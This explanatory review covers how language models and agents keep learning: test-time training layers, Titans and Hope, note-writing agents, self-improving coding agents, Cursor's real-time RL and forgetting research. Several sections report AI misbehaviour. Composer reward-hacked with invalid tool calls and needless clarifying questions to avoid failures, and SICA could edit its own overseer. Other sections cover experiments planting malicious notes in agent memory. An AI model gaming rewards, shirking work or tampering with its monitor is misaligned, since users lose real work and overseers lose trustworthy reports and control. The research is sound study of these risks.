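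A key at right angles to the first, such as $(0, 1)$, causes no interference. One step towards a value of 4 for this key changes $W$ to $(1.5, 2)$, and the layer still recalls 1.5 for the first key. The key $(0.6, 0.8)$ overlaps with the first. With $W$ back at $(1.5, 0)$, the layer recalls 0.9 for this key before storing anything under it. If the correct value is 0, one step changes $W$ to $(1.23, -0.36)$, and the layer then recalls only 1.23 for the first key. Catastrophic forgetting in larger networks comes from the same kind of interference.

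The inner network's weights are *fast weights*, which change with each text. The others are *slow weights*, which change only in ordinary training. Researchers have worked with this distinction since the 1980s. In a TTT layer, the slow weights turn each token into a key, a value and a query, so they determine the inner network's inputs and prediction targets. Ordinary training adjusts the slow weights and the inner network's starting weights so that the whole model predicts the next token better after the inner steps.

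Each inner step uses the weights from the previous step, which makes the layer slow on chips built for parallel work. Sun and colleagues therefore compute the gradients for 16 tokens at a time from the same weights. Computing every gradient from starting weights of zero would be faster still, but it would turn the layer into linear attention, an older design that adds each new pair without accounting for what is already stored. In the example, repeating the first pair would then give recalled values of 1, 2 and 3, overshooting the correct value of 2. In a model with 125 million weights, reducing the batch size from 2,048 tokens to 16 lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

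Sun and colleagues compared models of up to 1.3 billion weights with a transformer and Mamba, a recurrent design. With 2,000 tokens of context and equal computation, the version whose inner network was a matrix did about as well as both. With 8,000 tokens or more, it beat Mamba, whose predictions stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens. A two-layer inner network made better use of long texts, but moving its larger state in and out of the chip's memory slowed it down. *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) uses the same kind of layer for video, again with different fast weights for every sequence.

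### Titans: surprise and decay

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added two terms to this kind of memory at Google Research. Its weights change according to

$$S_t = \mu_t S_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad W_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\,W_{t-1} + S_t$$

where $\ell$ is the squared error in predicting the value of token $x_t$ from its key. The gradient measures surprise. If the memory already predicts the right value, the gradient is zero and the token adds nothing new. A token that contradicts what the memory holds produces a large gradient and a large change.

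The term $\mu_t S_{t-1}$ carries earlier surprise forward. In the example, with $\mu$ at 0.5 and no decay, the recalled value rises from 1 to 1.5, then to 1.75, and approaches 2, even if the pair never appears again and later tokens cause no errors. The term repeats the earlier change, so it directly strengthens the surprising item, although Behrouz and colleagues intend it to help the memory keep information that follows a surprising moment.

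The term $\alpha_t$ controls decay, and ranges from 0, where the memory keeps its old content, to 1, where it clears everything. If $\alpha$ stayed at 0.01, a stored value would lose half its strength in about 69 tokens. The network computes $\alpha$, $\mu$ and $\eta$ from each token, so ordinary training can teach it to clear the memory at some points in a text and preserve it at others. Removing decay raised perplexity from 27.0 to 29.0, more than removing any other part did.

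Titans combine this memory with attention to nearby text and fixed vectors that hold knowledge about the task. At 760 million weights, the two best versions averaged 52.5% on eight language and reasoning tests, compared with 48.6% for a transformer and 51.4% for the best competing model that combined attention with a recurrent layer. One of these versions found a number hidden in 16,000 tokens 97.4% of the time, while the earlier TTT layers found it 4.4% of the time.

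The original Titans paper came without code. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the design at a small scale from the paper's description. The memory helped, but the full model didn't always beat standard ones. In film recommendation, adding the memory raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, while an established model scored 0.45.

They also froze everything except the memory and trained it on unseen news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training slowly made it worse. One possible reason is that the frozen slow weights kept producing the same keys and values while the memory changed. The experiment used short sequences, so it provides little evidence about the long texts Titans were designed for. Still, it suggests that continued gradient steps alone don't enable a memory module to keep learning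 over the long term.

### Hope: blocks that change at different rates

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, describe a model as a set of learning problems nested inside one another, each with its own rate of updating. A transformer has only the two extremes. Its attention adapts to every token, while its feed-forward blocks, which store much of what it learned in training, never change during use. Hope, their model, adds rates in between with a chain of blocks. Block $i$ adds up its gradients over $C_i$ tokens and then makes one change:

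$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{last } C_i \text{ tokens}} \eta_t \nabla L(\theta_i; x_t)$$

If three blocks update every 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, a text of 8,192 tokens changes them 16 times, 4 times and once, respectively. When new text overwrites something in the fastest block, a slower one may still hold it. Slower blocks can also pass knowledge back to faster ones, because they help set the faster blocks' starting weights.

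Hope places a modified Titans memory before this chain. In Titans, slow weights compute the keys, values, step sizes and decay. In Hope, small networks that change during reading compute these and also produce the memory's training targets. Part of the learning rule therefore changes with the text, but this is only a limited form of self-designed learning because engineers still fixed the form of the update. The researchers trained several designs from scratch and averaged their accuracy on eight tests.

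| Design | 760 million weights, 30 billion training tokens | 1.3 billion weights, 100 billion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| TTT layers | 49.4% | 55.6% |
| Titans | 51.7% | 56.8% |
| Hope | 52.3% | 58.0% |

The 49.4% average is calculated from the eight scores in the paper, which prints the average as 47.3%. Removing the chain of blocks lowered Hope's reasoning score by only 0.8 points, so most of its lead comes from other parts. Hope was worse than the transformer at retrieving exact details. It found a long random identifier hidden in 16,000 tokens 24.8% of the time, compared with 40.8% for the transformer.

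To test continual learning, the researchers modified Meta's Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights so that the existing feed-forward blocks could change at different rates, then trained the models on 15 billion more tokens. The modified models learned new categories of customer requests and encyclopaedia entries over time better than models trained with elastic weight consolidation and Llama models that learned from examples in the context.

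In another test, models learned to translate two rarely written languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context. An ordinary Llama model could translate each language when it learned them separately, but lost most of this ability when it learned one after the other. A version with three added levels of memory learned them one after the other and almost matched the ordinary model's results from learning them separately. This is the best evidence that memory levels that change at different rates reduce forgetting, though it covers only two languages.

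Behrouz and colleagues say that forgetting is not "solved" in general. A follow-up, *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026), borrows the idea of several timescales but not the changing weights. Its system keeps recent prompts and responses in one cache and the frequent or important ones in another. The caches supplied a match for 47.7% of requests on a set of 310 prompts. This may save computation, but it doesn't test Hope's way of learning.

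### Training on the text itself

Keys and values aren't essential to test-time training. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let a language model continue its ordinary training on whatever it is reading. The model updates its weights after every batch of $b$ tokens:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \frac{\eta}{b} \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

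Here $\ell_t$ is the loss on predicting token $t$. An older method called dynamic evaluation does much the same, but with a model whose earlier training took no account of these updates. That training minimises the first of the following losses, while Tandon and colleagues minimise the second (shown for $b = 1$):

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_0) \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

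The first loss measures how well the model predicts with its starting weights unchanged, and the second measures how well it predicts as it updates them. In a small model without attention, these updates barely helped after training with the first loss. After training with the second, the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

The full-size version attends to the latest 8,000 tokens and updates its weights every 1,000 tokens. It updates feed-forward layers only in the last quarter of the network, because updating fewer layers made poor use of long texts and updating those in half the network gave little further benefit. Each block in that last quarter also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

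With 3 billion weights, this model predicted text better than a transformer with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens. Its predictions were already better during the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so learning while reading does not explain all of the advantage. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can specialise in the beginning of a text because later updates will adapt them to the rest. The updates still matter, since a model with the same limited attention and no updates did much worse on long texts.

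The updates preserve general patterns better than exact details. In a context of 128,000 tokens, the model found a hidden number in 5% of attempts, while a model with full attention found it in 86%. A coding assistant built this way might pick up a new library's conventions but lose the exact name of a function it read about earlier.

An agent also reads its own output, and this model trains on that text too. Tandon and colleagues had it continue passages from books for 8,000 tokens. These continuations were more predictable to another language model than those of a full-attention transformer, and about 20 samples looked reasonable to the researchers. This is limited evidence for how an agent would behave if it trained on its own output for months, as it might in use.

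### What survives a session

| Design | What changes during reading | What the next text starts from |
|---|---|---|
| TTT layers | The small network inside each layer | Starting weights from ordinary training |
| Titans | The memory network | A starting memory from ordinary training |
| Hope | The memory networks and the chain of blocks | Depends on the version; in one, each faster block restarts when its stretch of text ends |
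| End-to-end training | Some feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network | Starting weights from ordinary training |

These designs don't fit neatly into Pacchiardi and colleagues' three levels. Their weights change, as in parameter-based learning, but what they learn is usually lost when the text ends, as in in-context learning. The Nested Learning paper classifies test-time training as in-context learning for this reason, and Hou and colleagues use persistence to distinguish learning during use from extra computation on a single question. Tandon and colleagues still call their method continual learning, because it adapts to one individual's stream of text and has no boundary between training and use.

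The first two designs and the end-to-end method are ways of handling long texts, and they don't meet the definition of continual learning as learning that continues throughout a system's working life. Hope comes closer, because its slower blocks could carry knowledge from one session to the next, but its published tests don't follow an assistant across sessions. None of these papers shows an agent improving over weeks of use. Hope's longest test covered 10 million tokens, but it involved answering questions about facts scattered through one long document.

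An assistant could save its fast weights at the end of the day and load them the next morning. But ordinary training prepares those weights to start afresh with each text, and nothing ensures they will still learn well after a thousand sessions. Some evidence supports trying to keep them. Tandon and colleagues cite a robot-control system that adapted to video of its workstation and improved much more when researchers didn't reset it.

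### Speed and inspection

At 128,000 tokens, the end-to-end model processed text 2.7 times as fast as a transformer with full attention. But training it took 3.4 times as long at 8,000 tokens, and most pretraining uses texts of about that length or shorter. The researchers suggest starting from an existing transformer so that only a small part of training is slow, but they haven't tested this. Users also can't share fast weights. The 760-million-weight version has 88 million fast weights, so each open session needs 176 megabytes to store them at two bytes per weight.

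The contents of such a memory are hard to determine. In the example, two steps on the first key and one on the overlapping key left $W$ at $(1.23, -0.36)$. A single step towards a value of 2 for the key $(1.23, -0.36)$ would have produced the same weights, so the weights alone don't show what the layer has read. An inspector can test particular keys but has to know which ones to try. A wrong association in fast weights is also harder to delete than a wrong note, because it overlaps with correct ones.

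Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told IBM's own publication that developers rely on static weights to build trust, and that models that behave differently for different users would create security and consistency problems. Resetting the fast weights limits these problems but also makes the assistant forget the new library.

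## Learning by writing to memory instead of changing weights

A coding assistant can also write what it learned about the library in a text file and read the file in its next session. The model stays frozen, but its input changes. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_k$ for the $k$th task and $m_k$ for the memory at that point, the agent acts and learns according to

$$a \sim \pi_\theta\big(\cdot \mid x_k, \mathrm{Search}(m_k, x_k)\big), \qquad m_{k+1} = \mathrm{Write}(m_k, \tau_k, f_k)$$

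Here $a$ is an action, $\tau_k$ is the record of what the agent did on the task, and $f_k$ is the feedback it received. Only $m$ changes from one task to the next, so the agent's improvement depends on how well it writes and retrieves lessons.

### From a failed attempt to a note

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) divides this cycle among three models. An Actor attempts the task, an Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model describes in words what to do better. These reflections go into a long-term memory that the Actor reads before its next attempt. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent fails a coding problem three times, rereads its records, and finds that it has repeatedly failed to handle empty input lists. It stores this as a note, retrieves the note before the next attempt, and checks for empty lists. Shinn et al.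 report that Reflexion solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, compared with 80% for GPT-4.

Voyager, the Minecraft agent that picks its own tasks, stores programs instead of advice. GPT-4 writes a program for each task, revises it in response to errors and observations from the game, and checks whether it worked. The agent keeps successful programs in a library and can combine them into longer ones. New programs don't overwrite old ones, so the agent keeps its earlier skills. Wang et al. (2024) found that the agent collected 3.1 times as many different items as earlier agents and could use its library in a new Minecraft world.

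Later designs make different choices at each step of the cycle.

| Step | Options | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Get feedback | Test results, a person's correction, or a model's own verdict | A model can always give a verdict, but it may be wrong |
| Choose what to store | The full record or a short lesson | A record is long and tied to one task; a lesson can leave out the detail that mattered |
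| Choose when to write | During the task or after it | A note from the middle of a task can preserve a confident mistake |
| Search | Load everything, look up similar entries, or let the agent search | Loading everything fills the context; a search can miss the right entry |
| Revise and forget | Rewrite the whole memory, edit single entries, or keep everything | Rewriting can lose detail; keeping everything preserves errors |

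Some commercial tools leave much of the memory management to the model. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes memory tools from Anthropic that let a model create, read, update and delete files across conversations.

### Records or lessons

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared full records with short lessons. After each task, the agent's language model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes up to three lessons, drawing strategies from successes and mistakes to avoid from failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content.

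To find a lesson later, the system converts each task request into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions, which the system measures by

$$\mathrm{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

It then adds the lessons from the most similar earlier task to the agent's instructions. In one test, an agent without memory looked for the date of a customer's first purchase only in the recent orders and gave the wrong date. With a lesson from earlier tasks, the agent opened the full order history and found the right one.

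On WebArena, a set of 684 tasks on simulated websites, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 40.5% of tasks without memory, 42.1% with full records of past attempts, and 48.8% with ReasoningBank. The lessons increased the text the models processed by only about 4%. On 500 real software bugs, the agent's fix rate rose from 34.2% to 38.8%.

Retrieving more lessons can make an agent less successful. On WebArena's shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 49.7% of the time with lessons from one earlier task but 44.4% with lessons from four, compared with 39.0% without memory. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that extra lessons bring conflicts and noise. Even a correct lesson can therefore do harm if the search returns it at the wrong time.

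The model's verdicts were right only 72.7% of the time on these tasks. Simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% all led to similar success rates, so the method tolerates many wrong verdicts. However, the system never merges or deletes lessons, so wrong ones stay indefinitely.

### Editing one entry at a time

Some agents instead keep a single document of advice and have a model rewrite it after each task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) shows how this can fail. An agent working with simulated apps, such as email, had built up 18,282 tokens of advice and reached 66.7% accuracy. At the next step, the model condensed the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had reached without any advice.

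Their method, ACE, prevents this collapse by limiting what each update can change. A Generator attempts the task, a Reflector extracts lessons from the attempt, and a Curator turns them into a few short entries. Ordinary code then adds these entries to the list, so no model rewrites the whole list. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, which record how often the Generator marked it helpful or harmful. A separate step removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings. On the standard app tasks, the average of two success measures rose from 53.3% to 70.3% with these small edits, but only to 56.9% when the model rewrote the whole list.

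ACE also depends on good feedback. In the app tasks, code either runs or fails, and the agent learned almost as much from this signal as from correct answers. Labelling terms in financial documents provides no such signal. When the agent learned while labelling, its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% with the correct answers but fell to 67.3% without them.

Zhang and colleagues also told a Reflector to insert harmful advice. When it did so at every fifth step, accuracy on the financial task was 76.1%, slightly below the 78.3% without sabotage, so useful entries can evidently compensate for occasional bad ones. When it did so at every step, accuracy dropped to 66.7%, which was lower than the model's accuracy without any memory.

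A follow-up, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), also revises the procedure for writing the context, which brings it close to what Liu and van der Schaar want from a learning agent. It reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts.

### Skills, tools and an agent's own program

An agent's memory can also contain tools. Live-SWE-agent starts with a minimal program around its model and extends that program by writing tools while it fixes software faults. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that this raised Live-SWE-agent's success rate from 70.6% to 75.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 faults that Ouyang and colleagues used. It also lists CODESKILL, which uses reinforcement learning to manage a library of skills and gained 8.24 points on a test of command-line tasks.

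SICA, which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) describe in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, can edit all of its own code except the language models it calls. It takes a set of tests, then stores its code and results in an archive. The best version so far studies the archive, chooses an improvement and programs the next version. The measure of "best" combines accuracy, cost and time:

$$U = 0.5\,p_{\text{score}} + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{p_{\text{cost}}}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{p_{\text{time}}}{300\text{ s}}\right)\right)$$

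An agent that scores 0.5 and spends $2 and 120 seconds per problem gets a value of 0.60. Running out of time halves this value. A weakness of the formula is that an agent that gave up immediately, spending nothing, would get 0.50, the same as one that solved every problem using all the permitted time and money.

The first version of SICA could change a file only by overwriting all of it, so it soon wrote itself tools for changing selected lines. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, its score on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% and ended at 51%. The score fell from 44% to 27% in the round just before the peak. The same 50 problems were used to help select the best version and to calculate the reported score, so some of the gain may not carry over to other problems. In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, SICA improved little, probably because its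 reasoning model already answered them well on its own.

As SICA runs, a second model checks it every 30 seconds and can stop it if it gets stuck or strays from its task. SICA could also edit this overseer, so the safeguard was not outside the agent's control.

Later systems have scored higher, and some use stricter tests. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites one that solved 78.3% of 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified, though with a newer model than SICA's. It also describes AIDE², which keeps a change to its own program only after testing it with an evaluation hidden from the agent. This makes it harder for the agent to improve its score by fitting the test.

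### Sharing lessons at a simulated bank

Many companies already let agents search their documents. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested whether adding lessons from experience improves on document search alone. Their agent served simulated bank customers and could search about 700 policy documents. It attempted each of 97 tasks four times, and a task counted as solved only if the bank's database ended in the correct state.

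One group of runs had no memory. In another, the agent was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. In a third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. After the conversation ended, the agent wrote its lessons as rules for what to do in a given situation. If it had failed and didn't know the correct solution, it could record only what to avoid.

| | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
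|---|---|---|
| Document search only | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| With memory, told success or failure | 10.3% | – |
| With memory, also given corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| Reading the other model's finished memory | 28.9% | 31.4% |

Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory when it had corrections, and five when it had only the verdict. Each model also benefited from reading the other's rules, which suggests that the rules contain more than the habits of the model that wrote them.

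The agent improved when it met the same tasks again. In the first round, its memory already held lessons from earlier tasks, but it did no better than an agent without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task depends on its own rule. The result is therefore relevant to a bank whose customers keep bringing the same problems, but it doesn't show that an agent learns to handle new ones. Each condition ran only once, the feedback was always correct, and the researchers were testing their own company's memory system, Spark.

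### Removing a note removes the skill

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested how far an agent's skills depend on its notes. They gave a coding assistant a body on a simulated island and told it to be curious, but set it no task. They call the resulting agent Eko. Its context and the island reset every hour, but its files remain, including a log of past events and a file of knowledge and techniques. In the main experiment, they ran 13 copies of Eko for 30 hours each, all with Claude Opus 4.7.

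Afterwards, the researchers gave these agents one-hour tasks and compared them with agents whose memory files were empty. The experienced agents carried an average of 10.3 objects to the island's highest point, while the others carried 3.5. Both groups had the same weights, so the difference had to come from the files.

The island starts with 12 blocks, enough for two towers of five. Agent 2 had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produces more blocks, and it built six such towers on average. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique, it built two. Its scores on the other three tasks didn't change.

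Readable notes let a person correct an error, delete confidential information or restore an earlier copy of the file. But an edit can have side effects. Without its note on throwing blocks while jumping, Agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of one to throw a block onto the highest point, yet it got more objects there in a separate task. It probably placed them by hand, which was slower but more reliable than throwing.

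Some experienced agents did worse than beginners. Agent 7 had written in its memory that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. The belief was false, and the agent built significantly taller towers once the researchers erased it. Agents sometimes correct such errors themselves. Agent 9 had recorded that it could not place the rock, but later tried from a greater height and succeeded.

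### How one false note spreads

Suppose the coding assistant calls the new library's bulk-upload function while the test server is down. The call fails, and the assistant writes: "Bulk upload does not work. Upload files one at a time." On its next task, it finds and follows the note. The upload is slow but succeeds, so the assistant marks the note as helpful and adds another: "Uploading files one at a time is reliable." A later search returns both notes, and the second seems to confirm the first.

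The assistant now has no reason to try bulk upload again, so it rarely gets the evidence that would correct its false belief. If it has a 2% chance of trying the function on each task, the belief has a 36% chance of surviving 50 tasks. Meanwhile, the assistant may write the slow method into dozens of programs and later take them as examples of how the team works.

Other assistants can pick up the same belief from a shared memory. Spark merges a repeated lesson into the existing entry as supporting evidence, so a mistake that several assistants copied could look independently confirmed. Spark also ranks lessons partly by whether agents found them useful, but agents would report the false note as useful because the slow method works.

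Deleting the first note would leave the second note and the programs in place. Cloos and colleagues had to remove every mention of a belief from both of an agent's memory files. An assistant could make such mistakes easier to undo by recording, for each note, the evidence behind it and the later notes that depend on it. Writing "Bulk upload failed once, while the server may have been down" also gives the assistant a reason to try again, which the original wording does not.

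### Choosing what to forget

Eko's files grew roughly in proportion to the time on the island, and the agents rarely deleted anything. A larger memory makes it harder to retrieve the right entry, but summarising it can lose information. Tablan and colleagues cite a study in which condensing an agent's context lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped constraints on its behaviour.

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, instead give each entry $m$ a score for its net value per byte:

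$$\rho(m) = \frac{\hat V(m) - \lambda \hat H(m)}{b(m)}$$

The value $\hat V$ is higher if the agent is likely to retrieve the entry, if the entry helps when retrieved, and if it condenses a long record into a short lesson. The harm $\hat H$ is higher if the entry is specific and far from the agent's current work, or if its origin is doubtful. The entry's size is $b$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of harm. With $\lambda = 1$, a 2-kilobyte lesson with value 6 and harm 1 scores 2.5 per kilobyte. A 12-kilobyte record with value 9 and harm 3 scores 0.5, so the lesson takes priority although its net value is lower.

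They tested this with small language models on sequences of tasks in which later experience conflicted with earlier experience. They also planted four malicious notes in the memory and measured how often these misled the agent. The main results for a model with 3 billion weights were:

| What the agent keeps | Memory | Accuracy | Success of planted notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with a search that favours recent entries | 287 KB | 52.8% | 75% |
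| The most recent entries | 107 KB | 55.6% | 75% |
| The entries with the highest net value | 107 KB | 60.5% | 0% |
| Everything, with an exhaustive search | 287 KB | 62.1% | 100% |

The last row qualifies the paper's title. The agent that kept everything and searched thoroughly was slightly more accurate than the one that forgot selectively. The problem with keeping everything was therefore partly poor retrieval, and deletion made the search easier. Selective forgetting has a clearer advantage in memory size and in protection from planted notes. That protection came from checking each entry's origin. Without the check, planted notes succeeded 75% of the time. With it, attackers who disguised their notes as the agent's own still had some success, up to 30% with 15 notes.

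An honest mistake is harder to catch because the agent did write the note. Wu and colleagues estimate how much an entry helps by measuring how closely the model's repeated answers agree, without checking whether they are correct. If the note about bulk upload leads the assistant to give the same wrong advice every time, the note can score as helpful and stay in memory.

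## Updating a language model's weights from its use

A programmer's correction can also be trained into the coding assistant's weights, so the assistant doesn't have to find a stored note and interpret it correctly. But this requires turning an ordinary conversation into a reward or a target for gradient descent, and every update can damage what the model already does well.

### From a reaction to a training signal

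*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses whatever follows an assistant's action as evidence about that action. After a coding assistant edits a file, for example, the programmer may keep or undo the edit, the tests may pass or fail, and the next message may be a thank-you or a complaint. Some of this evidence is evaluative, meaning it shows how good the action was. A reply such as "you should have checked the file first" is also directive, because it shows what the assistant should have done instead.

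In this system, a separate language model, the judge, rates each action several times as +1, −1 or 0, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the reply to an action contains a useful correction, the judge also condenses it into a short hint.

These signals are noisy. A programmer may keep a poor edit for lack of time, or undo a good one because the plan changed. Passing tests show only that the code does what the tests check, and a user who moves on to a new request without comment may be satisfied or may have given up on the previous one. The signals can also come late, since a hidden bug may surface weeks after the conversation that produced it.

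### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' responses, a method it calls real-time RL (reinforcement learning). Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) says that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the model.

Cursor starts each cycle with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. It converts the users' responses into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if it finds no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

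The short cycle keeps training on-policy or nearly so, meaning the model learns from the behaviour of its current version. With older data, an update might correct a habit the model has already lost. Even with fresh data, the signal is so noisy that the model needs large batches to improve.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. The share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The reward also depends partly on the model's edits, so the 2.28% rise may reflect success at the training objective more than better code.

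The training also led to reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend. Composer calls tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose it has a 20% chance of succeeding at a hard task, and the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. Trying earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded example carries no penalty. Cursor now counts invalid calls as failures, so in this example they would earn −1 and trying would be the better choice.

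Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never penalized asking too many. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if staff hadn't noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each attempted hack amounts to a bug report. This holds only if users can tell that something went wrong, and they can notice a needless question more easily than a subtle bug in an edit they accepted. Most feedback now arrives within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents work alone for longer, because users will then judge a finished result.

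These updates are frequent, but judged by the four questions they are still close to external training, because Cursor controls every step from selecting the data to releasing the result.

### Why reinforcement learning can forget less

Tests can stop a damaged checkpoint from reaching users, and the choice of training method can make damage less likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested them on six benchmarks of other abilities. As the models improved at their new task, their other abilities declined substantially with supervised fine-tuning but hardly changed with reinforcement learning.

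Shenfeld and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the starting model. Suppose the coding assistant has two correct ways to open a file. It uses the first 40% of the time and the second 10%, and makes a mistake the other 50%. If training keeps only its correct attempts, it ends up using the first way 80% of the time and the second 20%. The KL divergence of the new behaviour from the old is 0.69. If a company instead trains it on examples that always use the second way, it is just as accurate, but the divergence is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only a model's correct attempts gives the distribution closest to the original among all those that are always correct.

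They tested the idea on a small image network that had learned to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. For an even digit, any even answer counted as correct, so the task had many equally good solutions. They trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing. The divergence from the starting network, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes accounted for at most 58%, even when they weighted each change by its importance, much as elastic weight consolidation does. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

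Two more tests support this explanation. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers closest to the starting network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, methods that trained on the model's own answers forgot less than methods that used outside answers, whether or not they also learned from mistakes.

Later evidence is mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that a larger divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each comparison had only six data points. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found no such relationship for models trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in *RL's Razor*. GRPO samples several answers to each question and scores each one against the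 others.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspect that earlier tests were too easy. A model may have seen similar material in pre-training if the test tasks are older than the model. They trained models that process images and text on five recent tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused catastrophic forgetting here too. They argue that the relevant divergence is the one on the old tasks, and prove that

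$$|\eta(\pi_{\text{old}}) - \eta(\pi_{\text{new}})| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}})}$$

where $\eta$ is the average reward on an old task, $B$ the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the average divergence per token on that task. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 100 tokens, an average divergence of 0.0001 guarantees a loss of at most 0.07. The divergence on the new task is a good substitute only if the tasks are similar.

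A system can also limit forgetting directly. Luo and colleagues penalised changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks, which reduced forgetting without stored data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined a penalty on KL divergence with replay of data resembling the original training data. This combination reduced forgetting more than sevenfold, and the model learned the new task as well as it did without it.

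### Learning from a demonstration

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but sometimes an agent has only an example of a good answer, such as a programmer's corrected code. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to learn from such examples on-policy. The same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher sees a question $x$ and a demonstration $c$, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training brings its probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's by reducing

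$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

In practice, swapping the two distributions worked better. On a tool-use test, a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model chose the right call 42% of the time without help and every time when shown a demonstration. The model shown a demonstration, which served as the teacher, diverged from the original model by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations, so the student had to change less to match it.

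The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles.

| Method | Direct questions fully correct | Questions that use the facts indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the text of the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
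| No training, with the right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

The last row shows that the model did slightly better by reading the right article than by learning its contents. But a real search would sometimes return the wrong article.

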